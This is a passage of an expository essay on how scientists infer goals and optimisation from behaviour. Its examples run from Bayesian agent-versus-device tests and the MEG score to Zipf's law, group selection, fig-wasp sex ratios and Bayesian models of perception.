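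Uniformly random choice may be the wrong comparison, since real people's choices tend to cluster. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also create artificial shoppers by combining choices made by different participants. In their example with two budgets, uniformly random shoppers fail about 12% of the time. The recombined shoppers fail 25% of the time if the participants chose near the point where the budgets cross, and never if they chose in certain other places.

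None of this distinguishes an optimiser from a machine that follows a fixed rule. A machine that always spends half its money on apples and half on pears will never violate GARP, because its purchases maximise the same increasing utility function whatever the prices.

### Goals against mechanical rules

Orseau and colleagues make the machine an explicit competitor. They call a system an agent if we describe it by the function it optimises, and a device if we describe it directly by how it responds to its inputs. Let $M_g$ be the probability that the whole set of agents gives to the observed behaviour, averaged over possible goals, and $M_d$ the same for the set of devices. With equal prior probabilities for the two sets, Bayes' theorem gives

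$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The test case is a triangle that moves up, down, left and right in a small maze with four coloured balloons. An agent heads for one of the balloons. It makes the best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$, and the calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$. A device's move depends only on what is in the cell in front of it and on its last move. That gives 24 situations, with an unknown probability for each of the four moves in each situation. The first time a device meets a situation, every move has a probability of 1/4. The second time, the move it made before has a probability of 2/5.

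Averaging penalises flexible explanations automatically. A set of rules that could have produced almost any path gives only a little probability to each one, including the path that the triangle took. Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle themselves, and the likelihoods they report imply these odds:

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
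| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Made 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon was hard to reach. A long journey that ends there is difficult to explain by a device that senses only one cell ahead.

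In the last row, the comparison is between two bad explanations. A third hypothesis, that every move has a probability of exactly 1/4, would have beaten the devices by about 20 to 1 and the agents by about 240 to 1. The method excludes this hypothesis because it assumes that everything is either one of its agents or one of its devices.

Changing what counts as an agent can also reverse the result. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The odds favoured a device by about a trillion to 1 when agents had to keep a single goal for life, but favoured an agent by an even larger factor when Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. Both figures are correct for their own set of hypotheses, but we can't use either to decide whether people who change their minds should count as having goals.

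Enlarging the set of devices favours the explanation without an optimiser. An agent's goal and planning method together form a program, so a set of devices that includes every program also includes every agent. Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device then adds at most a fixed length to the description, that of a general planning program. They suggest, among other things, penalising programs that take a long time to run, which makes it harder to explain a planner as a simple device.

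### Ten steps to the right

A smaller example shows where such odds come from. An object in a corridor takes ten steps, all to the right. One hypothesis is that it moves left or right at random. Another is that it is trying to reach one of eight places, all equally likely beforehand, and steps towards it with probability 0.9 each time. Only one of the eight is to its right, and the seven to its left add almost nothing to the probability of ten steps to the right. A third hypothesis is that the object is a device built to go right, with a prior weight of one quarter against a weight of 1 for the whole set of goals.

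| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of ten steps right | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 1 | 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| Wants to reach the place on the right | 1/8 | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 | 0.0436 |
| Device that goes right, with a 10% error rate | 1/4 | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 | 0.0872 |

The goal beats random movement by 0.0436 / 0.00098, or about 45 to 1. An observer who considered only these two hypotheses would be confident of having found an optimiser. But the device beats the goal by 2 to 1. If the device never errs, it gives the ten steps a probability of 1 and beats the goal by 5.7 to 1.

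Watching for longer strengthens the case against random movement but doesn't help distinguish the goal from the imperfect device, because both give every step the same probability. After twenty steps to the right, the goal is about 16,000 times as probable as random movement, but still only half as probable as the imperfect device.

The goal is at a disadvantage partly because the observer chose it after the object moved. If the observer had named the right-hand place beforehand, the goal's weight would be 1 instead of 1/8, and it would be favoured over the device by 4 to 1. The device's weight of 1/4 is a judgement about how common such devices are, and the observer cannot work it out from the ten steps.

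The observer learns more by changing the environment than by watching more steps. Suppose we move whatever was at the right-hand end to the left, and the object turns round and steps left. That step had a probability of 0.9 under the goal hypothesis and 0.1 under the imperfect device, so odds of 2 to 1 for the device become 4.5 to 1 for the goal. The step also rules out a device that never errs. The observer should then consider a better device, such as one that turns towards a smell, and might test it by blocking the direct route to see whether the object finds a way round.

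### How well does a goal predict?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's criterion into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In the paper's example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time.

The calculation starts from a hypothesis about the goal, here a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The goal doesn't determine how competent the mouse is, so for each achievable average utility, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This adds no assumption beyond the goal and the level of success. In this example, these are the Boltzmann policies, in which a number $\beta$ sets how strongly the mouse's choice depends on utility. The mouse moves at random when $\beta = 0$, approaches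 perfect performance as $\beta$ grows, and tends to avoid the cheese when $\beta$ is negative.

MEG is the predictive success of the best of these policies, less the success of a random guess:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the mouse's actual policy, $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that the goal predicts at level $\beta$, and $n$ is the number of available actions. The prediction fits this mouse best at $\beta = \log 2$, where the predicted probability of going towards the cheese is 80%. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

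Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, because the best $\beta$ halves to compensate. The score is zero for anything the system cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give policies like running away a negative score.

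MEG compares the goal only with chance, so it has the same weakness as the first comparison in the corridor. The score depends on the range of situations as well as on the mouse. A clockwork mouse that always goes right gets the full 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right. If the cheese is on each side half the time, the mouse gets 0, because knowing where the cheese is no longer helps to predict the mouse's movements.

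Achieving an easy goal is also weaker evidence of optimisation. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for an agent that had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the task became easier and the score for that goal fell. When they searched for whichever goal best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its path better than the goal it had been optimised for.

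Searching for the best goal brings back the emptiness problem. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if a goal may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little. They avoid this problem by choosing target variables, such as the mouse's final position, that exclude the actions, and they mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative. Their score is the maximum over all the goals considered, so adding goals can raise it but never lower it. The Bayesian comparison in the corridor is stricter because it gave the successful goal only one eighth of the prior weight.

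Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse may want this cheese, any cheese, cheese today or an end to its hunger, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that the mouse will fall into wherever it goes. Random movement then works as well as any other, and they think that whether such a mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we set up the model. When two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

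The black hole is less of a problem if we treat the score as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend. When utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, every policy scores 0, which is reasonable because the mouse's movements can't reveal whether it wants to fall in. The objection about detail is harder to answer. Two observers will calculate the same number if they agree on the candidate goals, the rivals and the prior weights, but they may have good reasons to disagree about all three. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the number measures how well a formal model fits a system, which is roughly what Dennett's criterion requires.

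### Bad at getting what it wants

If we judge goals by predictive success, we may misread agents that pursue their goals badly. *Goal-directedness*, a forum post, describes a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water. The hypothesis that it wants sugar predicts its flight reasonably well. But a wasp that was perfect at collecting sugar would avoid the trap, because it would die there, so "it wants to be trapped" ranks higher on most ways of combining accuracy, explanatory power and simplicity. Similarly, if a weak chess player loses most of her games against a stronger one, the best explanation may seem to be that she is trying to lose.

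MEG deals with the chess player better than with the wasp, because random errors make a goal harder to detect, while a systematic error can make it look like its opposite. The best $\beta$ is positive whenever a policy achieves more utility than random moves would, so for hers to be positive, the chess player needs only to lose less often than someone moving her pieces at random. But a wasp that flies into the trap may collect less sugar in its life than one that wandered aimlessly. If so, the best $\beta$ for sugar is negative, and the wasp appears to avoid sugar.

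The forum post's remedy is to explain behaviour by a goal together with constraints on the agent: how far it can reason ahead, what it knows and what it wrongly believes. We can then say that the wasp wants sugar and doesn't understand traps. In another of the post's examples, an animal avoids sweet berries that would be good for it because it can't tell them from poisonous ones. This looks irrational only to an observer who can tell the berries apart. If a sweet berry is worth 2 and a poisonous one −100, avoiding both is better than eating both once more than about one plant in fifty is poisonous.

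Constraints also give the observer more freedom, and with enough of it he can attribute any goal to anything. He could say, for example, that a stone wants to fly but cannot move. Armstrong and Mindermann's planners allowed this kind of explanation. An observer can limit the freedom by counting the constraints towards the length of the explanation, or by finding evidence for them outside the behaviour he is trying to explain. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that takes the second approach. It measures an agent's abilities in controlled tests, works out the best the agent could achieve on a task with those abilities, and compares its actual performance with that.

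For the wasp, we could put sugar water in an open dish and set an empty trap beside it. The wasp should go to the dish if it wants sugar and doesn't understand traps, and to the trap if it wants to be trapped.

### When a simpler story may replace the true one

Suppose we explain a robot's behaviour with one program, then discover that the robot is actually running a different one. *A note on judging explanations*, a comment in the same forum series, argues that this may not make our explanation any worse. If our program is simpler and has the same effects, it is the better explanation, because it predicts the robot's behaviour with less work. The comment says that such explanations aim only to account for behaviour.

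That standard is sensible for someone who wants predictions and will use them only where the two programs agree. A person playing against AlphaGo's network is better off assuming that it plays to win than trying to calculate its moves from its weights.

The problem is that "the same effects" usually means the same effects in the cases someone has checked. Imagine a robot that sorts parcels using a stored list of a thousand postcodes, each with the depot that was nearest when an engineer wrote the list. "It sends each parcel to the nearest depot" is far shorter than the list and has been right every time. When a new depot opens, the robot keeps sending parcels to the old ones. The short explanation is now wrong about where the parcels will go, and it would mislead an engineer who wanted to fix the robot, because it doesn't mention the list that needs updating. It was also false from the start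 as an account of how the robot works, however many parcels the robot had sorted correctly.

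## When have optimality explanations failed in biology and linguistics?

An engineer who doubted the short explanation of the parcel robot could open the robot and find its list of postcodes. Linguists have no such list to check when they try to explain how often people use different words. For about seventy years, some of their explanations for the same pattern have included an optimiser and others have not.

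### Several routes to one curve

Rank the words in a long English text from the most common to the rarest. The second word will turn up about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. The frequency $f$ of the word with rank $r$ roughly follows

$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1$$

Linguists call this Zipf's law, after George Kingsley Zipf. Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, reports that all languages follow it approximately, even Meroitic, an extinct language nobody can yet translate. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, tested how well three versions of the law fit more than 30,000 texts, and found that one version fitted over 40% of them.

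In 1949 Zipf explained his law by a principle of least effort. Speakers would save effort by using a few words for everything, while listeners would prefer a separate word for each meaning, and he took the law to be the balance between them. Zipf made this argument in words, and in 1953 the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot turned it into a calculation. Mitzenmacher sketches the calculation in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*.

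Suppose that long words cost more to transmit than short ones. An alphabet of $d$ letters allows $d$ words of one letter, $d^2$ of two letters and so on, so if a language uses up its short words first, the word with rank $j$ needs about $\log_d j$ letters. Let $C_j$ be its cost and $p_j$ its probability. The average cost per word is $C = \sum_j p_j C_j$, and the average information per word is $H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$. The cost per unit of information, $C/H$, is lowest when

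$$p_j = \frac{1}{e}\, 2^{-H C_j / C}$$

A word's probability therefore falls exponentially with the effort needed to produce it. Since that effort grows only with the logarithm of the word's frequency rank, probability falls as a power of rank, which is Zipf's law. An efficient language would follow this law, and real languages follow it, so it was natural to conclude that something had made them efficient.

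Simon (1955), in *On a class of skew distribution functions*, derived the same kind of curve without assuming that anything is optimised. In his model, a text grows one word at a time. The next word is new with a fixed probability $\psi$. Otherwise it repeats an earlier word, chosen in proportion to how often that word has already occurred. A word that has occurred fifty times is ten times as likely to come next as one that has occurred five times, so early leads tend to grow. Ferrer i Cancho and Servedio's formula for this model implies that the exponent is $\alpha = 1 - \psi$, which is 0.9 if one word in ten is new.

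Simon had noticed similar curves in the number of papers that scientists publish, the populations of cities, people's incomes and the number of species in a genus. He conjectured that the only thing these could have in common was the structure of the chance processes behind them. Efficient communication, for example, cannot explain the number of species in a genus.

Mandelbrot and Simon argued about this in six papers between 1959 and 1961. Mandelbrot called Simon's model circular, and Simon replied that none of the objections was valid. Both could derive the curve, so it was not evidence for one explanation over the other.

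### Typing at random

Miller's explanation in *Some Effects of Intermittent Silence* (1957) relies on neither efficiency nor repetition. He imagined a monkey at a typewriter that hits the space bar with probability 0.18, never twice in a row, and otherwise hits one of 26 letters at random. A "word" is whatever appears between two spaces.

| Letters in the word | Possible words | Ranks | How often each word occurs |
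|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 1 to 26 | 1 in 144 |
| 2 | 676 | 27 to 702 | 1 in 4,580 |
| 3 | 17,576 | 703 to 18,278 | 1 in 145,000 |

Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26, and so multiplies the typical rank by about 26. It also divides the probability of each word by 26/0.82, or 31.7, because the monkey has to hit another letter instead of the space bar, and it has to be the right letter. If probability falls by a factor of 31.7 whenever rank rises by a factor of 26, then

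$$\alpha = \frac{\log 31.7}{\log 26} = 1.06$$

When rounded, Miller's formula gives the word with rank $r$ a probability of $0.11/r$, close to the $0.10/r$ or so that Zipf had found in most languages. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) recounts that by 1965 Miller had concluded, "So Zipf was wrong."

That conclusion goes further than the argument. Miller showed that a writer can produce the curve without saving effort, but people may still save effort. The psychologist Davis Howes replied in 1968 that Miller's assumptions suited monkeys, and that Miller would have to show they also suited people in order to explain human language. Piantadosi agrees with Howes, because people know whole words and choose them for their meaning.

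Random typing also fails to reproduce the details of real text. In the monkey's text all three-letter words are equally common, whereas in English "the" is far more common than "cog". The lengths of real words do not follow the monkey's exponential distribution either (*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, 2024). Giving the letters unequal probabilities smooths the steps in the table, but Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, found that random texts failed three statistical tests comparing them with real ones, even when their settings were estimated from the real texts.

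Miller also noticed that his monkeys' output is the best possible code, given their constraints, for transmitting information word by word, because they use every short string of letters and use the shortest ones most. *Re-inventing Willis* concludes that his explanation and Mandelbrot's are identical, and *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* (2019) also objects to treating random typing and optimisation as independent. This is a fair point about the mathematics, but the two explanations still describe different causes, because the monkeys don't compare alternatives and nobody discards their less efficient texts. Since a text can be efficient without anything having optimised it, the efficiency of Zipf's curve is poor evidence that a search for efficiency produced it.

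### Looking for evidence beyond the curve

Piantadosi's main complaint is that almost everyone who has worked on Zipf's law has tried to derive it, but very few have tested the assumptions behind their derivations. *Unzipping Zipf's law* (Lestrade, 2017), for example, derives the curve by combining word classes of different sizes with the need for words to be specific enough to distinguish things and general enough to reuse. A well-known 2003 model balances the speaker's effort against the listener's, as Zipf had proposed, but it produces the law only when the weight between the two is about 0.41. It fails at 0.3 and 0.5, and nobody has an independent reason to expect 0.41.

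Piantadosi tested the theories on words for which they make different predictions. In English, Russian and Italian, the frequency of a number word is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number, so people say "two" about four times as often as "four". Random typing can't explain this, because the pattern depends on the words' meanings, and their spellings differ between the languages. The names of the planets and the months also come close to Zipf's law. This is a problem for theories that attribute the law to an efficient division of meanings, since the number of planets to name is largely fixed.

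Piantadosi also asked 25 people to write at least 2,000 words about eight creatures, including a Wug, a Plit and a Blicket, that emerge from a crashed spaceship. Nobody had used these names for these creatures before, so no language could have adapted them for efficiency yet. The frequencies of the names still came close to Zipf's law. Simon's model might explain this, if writers tend to return to the characters they have already written about most. However, Piantadosi averaged the writers' results by rank, and he warns that the pattern may not hold for each writer separately.

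Languages may still be under pressure for efficiency. Common words tend to be short, and speakers shorten words they use often, as when "telephone" became "phone". The correlation alone proves little, since a monkey typing at random also produces common words that are short. An experiment by Kanwal and colleagues in 2017 gives better evidence. Volunteers learnt names for two objects, one of which came up more often. Each object had its own long name, but both shared a short name that was quick to use but ambiguous. The volunteers settled on the efficient arrangement, with the short name for the common object and the long name for the rare one, only when they had to be both fast and accurate, as we would expect if they were trading speed against clarity.

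That supports least effort as an explanation of word length, but not of Zipf's law. Holme points out in *The eureka fallacy of optimization* that a word's length is fairly weakly linked to its frequency, while Zipf's law holds very accurately. He infers that some blind statistical smoothing must also be at work.

### Spandrels and second stories

Biologists have had a similar dispute about adaptations, the traits that natural selection shaped because of what they do. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues who treated nearly every trait as an adaptation. They began with the cathedral of San Marco in Venice, where a dome stands on rounded arches. Putting a dome on arches leaves tapering triangular spaces between them, called spandrels, whether or not the architect wants them. Artists filled the spandrels at San Marco with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor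 might think the architect had planned the building around them.

A trait can likewise begin as a by-product and acquire a use later. Gould and Lewontin gave the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* as an example. These might have shrunk as a side effect of changes in the head and hind legs. The animal may well have used them for something, but that would not show that selection made them small for that purpose.

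Gould and Lewontin also complained that when one adaptive explanation failed, biologists replaced it with another. Biologists had once explained the shape of Inuit faces as protection against cold, and later explained it as an adaptation for powerful chewing. Because there is always another adaptive explanation to try, evidence against any one of them can't refute the belief that some adaptive explanation must be true.

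The biologist John Maynard Smith had already answered similar criticism in 1978. He argued that biologists who test an optimality model take it for granted that nature optimises, and test only the model's more specific assumptions about which options the animal has, what selection is maximising, and how the trait is inherited. Geoff Parker and Maynard Smith said much the same in 1990. In their view, such models help biologists understand adaptations but do not demonstrate that selection produces the best solutions. The same defence suits optimality models of cognition.

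This is a sensible way to do research, but part of the criticism still holds. Biologists who assume optimisation at the start can't use a good fit as evidence for it. When the fit is bad, they will revise the constraints. Unless they check the new constraints by other means, this can protect a false explanation, as it did in the example of the stone that wants to fly.

### Birds that hold back, and beetles

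In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals restrain their breeding to keep their population from running out of food. He argued that restrained groups would survive and replace groups that bred without limit and starved.

The trouble is that selfish birds outbreed restrained ones within each group. Suppose 90% of the birds in a group are restrained and raise three chicks each, while the rest raise four. If the chicks take after their parents, the restrained share drops to 87% in one generation and to about a third in ten. Lecture notes from the University of Utah give two general reasons to expect the selfish birds to win: groups usually differ from one another less than individuals do, and groups last for many generations, so selection among them is slow.

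The ornithologist David Lack had put forward a simpler explanation for small clutches. Suppose five eggs produce four surviving chicks, but seven eggs produce only 3.5, because the parents can't find enough food. A bird that stops at five may look restrained, but it is raising as many chicks as it can. When researchers added eggs to nests, parents in many species raised more chicks than the number of eggs they had laid, which counts against Lack's explanation in its simplest form. Biologists then suggested that large broods reduce the parents' later survival or breeding. Gould and Lewontin might have called that a second story, but researchers can check its prediction about the parents separately, and some experiments have found such reductions.

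Whether selection between groups can work at all is a separate question, which Wade (1976) tested on flour beetles in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*. Every 37 days he selected populations by their number of adults, favouring large populations in one series and small ones in another, and compared them with a control series. After nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

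So selection between groups can be powerful. The Utah notes say that the beetles responded more strongly than models had predicted, and attribute this to a hidden assumption in the models about how genes produce their effects. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, which defends the idea, cites a review by Wade's student Charles Goodnight in which every laboratory experiment found group selection effective. But in these experiments people selected the groups, on a strict timetable. The experiments do not show that wild groups die out and multiply fast enough for group selection to have the same effect, and most biologists doubt that it matters much in nature.

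Wade selected flour beetle populations for small size, which he measured by counting adults. In a popular retelling, he selected for restraint and got cannibals, but he did not choose populations by how many eggs the females laid. Flour beetles eat their own species' eggs and young, so a population can shrink because its members breed less, eat more of each other's offspring, or develop more slowly. Later work on these lines found changes in cannibalism, among other differences. Someone who knew that Wade was selecting for small populations could have predicted the fall in numbers but not how it would happen. An observer who saw only the final populations and explained them as the result of selection for restraint would have been wrong about both the objective and the behaviour.

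### A prediction that could have failed

In most animals, mothers produce about as many sons as daughters, but some wasps produce far more daughters. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained this with a model that predicts a specific sex ratio for each situation.

Suppose $n$ mothers lay their eggs in the same fig. Their offspring mate with one another inside it, and only the mated daughters fly away. A lone mother's sons compete only with each other, so extra sons are a waste. With more mothers, an extra son takes some matings from other mothers' sons, so he is worth producing. Biologists call this local mate competition.

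Let one mother produce a fraction $x$ of sons while the others produce a fraction $s$, and let them all lay the same number of eggs. Her success is proportional to

$$W(x) = (1-x) + \frac{x}{x+(n-1)s}\,\big[(1-x)+(n-1)(1-s)\big]$$

The first term counts her daughters. The second counts the females that her sons fertilise, which is her share of the males multiplied by the number of females in the fig. Hamilton looked for an "unbeatable" sex ratio, one from which no mother gains by departing when everyone else uses it. The slope of $W$ must then be zero at $x = s$, which gives

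$$s^* = \frac{n-1}{2n}$$

The predicted proportion of sons is 1/4 for two mothers and 2/5 for five, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of mothers grows. It is zero for one mother, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

We can check the answer for two mothers who lay 20 eggs each. If both have 5 sons and 15 daughters, each scores 15 for her daughters and 15 for her sons' half of the 30 matings, for a total of 30. If one of them switches to either 4 or 6 sons, her score falls to 29.8. If both have 10 sons and 10 daughters, each scores only 20, and a mother who replaces one son with a daughter raises her score to 20.9. Selection would therefore push broods with equal numbers of sons and daughters towards more daughters.

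*Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical measurements from fig wasps. The third column below uses Hamilton's later formula, $(n-1)(2n-1)/[n(4n-1)]$. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* explains that inbreeding makes these mothers more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons, which favours a slightly larger bias.

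| Mothers in the fig | Sons predicted, simple formula | Sons predicted, with inbreeding | Sons measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As few as will do | As few as will do | About 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 35% | 40% |
| Many | Approaches 50% | Approaches 50% | Levels off around 50% |

Both formulas predict a rise towards equality from a strong bias. The data support this, but they don't show which formula is better. The measurements are closer to the simple formula, which leaves out something real, but they are rounded figures for many species, and the exact prediction also depends on how much the mothers' broods differ in size.

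Parasitic wasps, which lay their eggs in or on other insects, provide a further test. Suppose one mother has left 2 sons and 18 daughters on a host, and a second arrives with a single egg to lay. A daughter would give her one brood of grandchildren, whereas a son would share the 18 females with the first mother's two sons and fertilise six on average, giving her six broods. A latecomer who adds only a few eggs should therefore lay mostly sons, and in 1980 John Werren found that *Nasonia vitripennis* females do this.

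An optimality explanation of sex ratios has to rule out other causes. In these wasps fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons, so a female who is short of sperm will have more sons whether or not that benefits her. *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp* (Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in *Nasonia*. The theory's successes also differ in how strongly they support it. *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship* (Gardner and Hardy, 2020) extends the theory to predict how mothers should respond to sharing a site with their sisters. The extension agrees with observations of another family of wasps, but those observations prompted it, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand.

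Fig wasps can adjust the sex ratio of their offspring without counting their neighbours or calculating anything. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, let some mothers from five species lay for an hour and then killed them with ether. These mothers' offspring were 66–70% male, compared with 14–21% for mothers who laid for their whole lives. The wasps tend to lay their sons first, and in a crowded fig each mother lays fewer eggs. Suppose each mother lays 14 sons and then only daughters. If she is alone and lays 140 eggs, 10% are sons. If two mothers lay 56 eggs each, 25% are sons, and if four lay 35 each, 40% are. This crude rule reproduces the measurements in the table exactly.

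Hamilton's model therefore describes the sex ratios the wasps produce, but not how they decide. Selection may have favoured laying sons first because this produces a good sex ratio at every level of crowding, or for some other reason, in which case the match with Hamilton's formula is partly a spandrel. The five species usually have different numbers of mothers in a fig, but their shares of sons after one hour were almost identical. This suggests that selection has not finely adjusted the laying order to each species' circumstances.

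Even with that doubt, the sex-ratio theory is in a much better position than the principle of least effort. Researchers can count the mothers in a fig, so they have no free weight to tune until the curve fits. They can also change the number of mothers and see whether the broods change. The obvious alternative was the usual equal ratio of sons to daughters, which would have been visible in the data. Hamilton also started from a known process, selection on how many offspring a mother's children leave, and did not have to assume that the group benefits.

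### Why the stories persuade

People seem to be drawn to explanations based on purpose before they have had time to examine them. In a 2009 study, Deborah Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset asked students to judge explanations such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". Students who had to answer quickly accepted more of these than students who could take their time. They did not accept more false explanations that were purely physical, so haste had not simply made them careless. In 2013 Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston found that time pressure had a similar effect on professional physical scientists.

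These experiments concern snap judgements of single sentences. They may help explain why least effort first seemed a promising idea, but they don't fully explain why experts have debated the theory for decades. One possible further explanation is the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices work. Afterwards people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it does it. "Words follow this curve because speakers save effort" may give the same false sense of understanding, until someone tries to write out the steps from one speaker's effort to the frequencies of ten thousand words.

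Holme thinks the habit of explaining events by goals is partly learnt. People hear such explanations from early childhood, and scientists who want their readers to feel that they understand will offer more of them. He finds the same habit in physics. Fermat's principle, which gives the path of light as the solution to an optimisation problem, follows from the theory of electromagnetism. Other "principles" about maximising or minimising entropy or energy hold only in special cases, and when one fails, its supporters say it was only meant to indicate a general direction.

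This is why he demanded that people show optimisation instead of assuming it. Requiring them to watch the process at work would be too strict. Nobody watched selection shape the ancestors of fig wasps, so Hamilton's explanation would fail along with Zipf's. A more workable standard is evidence that would be surprising if there were no optimiser. A sex ratio that rises with the number of mothers partly meets this standard, though less so now that we know the wasps lay their sons first. Zipf's curve doesn't meet it, because random typing produces nearly the same curve.

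## Does a model optimised for a task explain a mind or a brain?

When Hamilton calculated the best sex ratio for a fig wasp, he already knew that natural selection favours mothers who leave more descendants. Psychologists and neuroscientists usually have to guess what a mental ability or brain circuit is for. They propose a task, work out the best way to do it, and compare that solution with people's behaviour or with recordings of neurons. If the two match, they infer that evolution or learning has optimised the mind or brain for the task.

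### Adjusting the model to the person

Many psychologists use Bayesian probability to find the best solution. Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, illustrate this with an experiment in which people sort bars by length. Half the bars belong to category A and half to category B. Lengths in both categories follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm, but A bars average 10 cm and B bars 12 cm. For a bar $x$ cm long, Bayes' theorem gives

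$$\log \frac{P(B \mid x)}{P(A \mid x)} = 2(x - 11)$$

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to answer "B" whenever the bar is longer than 11 cm. Someone who does this is right 84% of the time. Psychologists call such a person an ideal observer.

Real participants often favour one answer. Suppose one of them switches from "A" to "B" at 11.5 cm. A modeller can still describe her as optimal by changing the prior (how common she thinks each category is), the likelihood (what lengths she expects in each category) or the loss function (how bad she considers each mistake):

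| Change to the model | Her belief that an 11.5 cm bar is a B | Her belief that a 12.5 cm bar is a B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior: she thinks 73% of the bars are A | 50% | 88% |
| Likelihood: she thinks B bars average 13 cm | 50% | 95% |
| Loss: she minds calling an A bar "B" 2.7 times as much as the opposite mistake | 73% | 95% |

All three models put her switch at exactly 11.5 cm, so her answers don't distinguish between them. Asking how confident she is might do so, if she reports her confidence accurately.

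In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis complained that Bayesian modellers make such adjustments too freely, and called the resulting explanations "just-so stories". Modellers who choose the prior, likelihood and loss function after seeing the results can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

One of their examples concerns the perception of speed. Faint stripes usually seem to move more slowly than bold ones travelling at the same speed. Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained this in 2002 by supposing that people expect most things to move slowly. Suppose the eye measures a speed $v$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with variance $\tau^2$. The best estimate of the speed is then

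$$\hat v = v\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Faint stripes give a noisier measurement, so the prior has more influence. If $\sigma^2$ is $\tau^2/4$ for bold stripes and $\tau^2$ for faint ones, stripes moving at 10 degrees a second seem to move at 8 when bold and 5 when faint.

Other researchers then found that at high speeds, faint patterns can seem to move faster than bold ones. This contradicts the formula, in which more noise always lowers the estimate. However, Alan Stocker and Simoncelli had remarked in 2006 that their Bayesian model could fit such a result with a prior that rises again at high speeds. Bowers and Davis objected to this flexibility. Most of what we see is plausibly still or moving slowly, but the rise at high speeds needs support besides the result it would explain. Researchers could look for it by measuring how often different speeds occur in everyday scenes.

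Thomas Griffiths and three colleagues replied in the same year that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed the purpose of Bayesian models and had not compared the approach with specific alternatives. They regard the Bayesian approach as a framework for building models that researchers can test individually, and they don't expect one model's failure to refute the framework. This argument resembles Maynard Smith's defence of optimality models in biology and has the same limitation. A model that fits well can help to show what people expect and value, but not that they are optimal.

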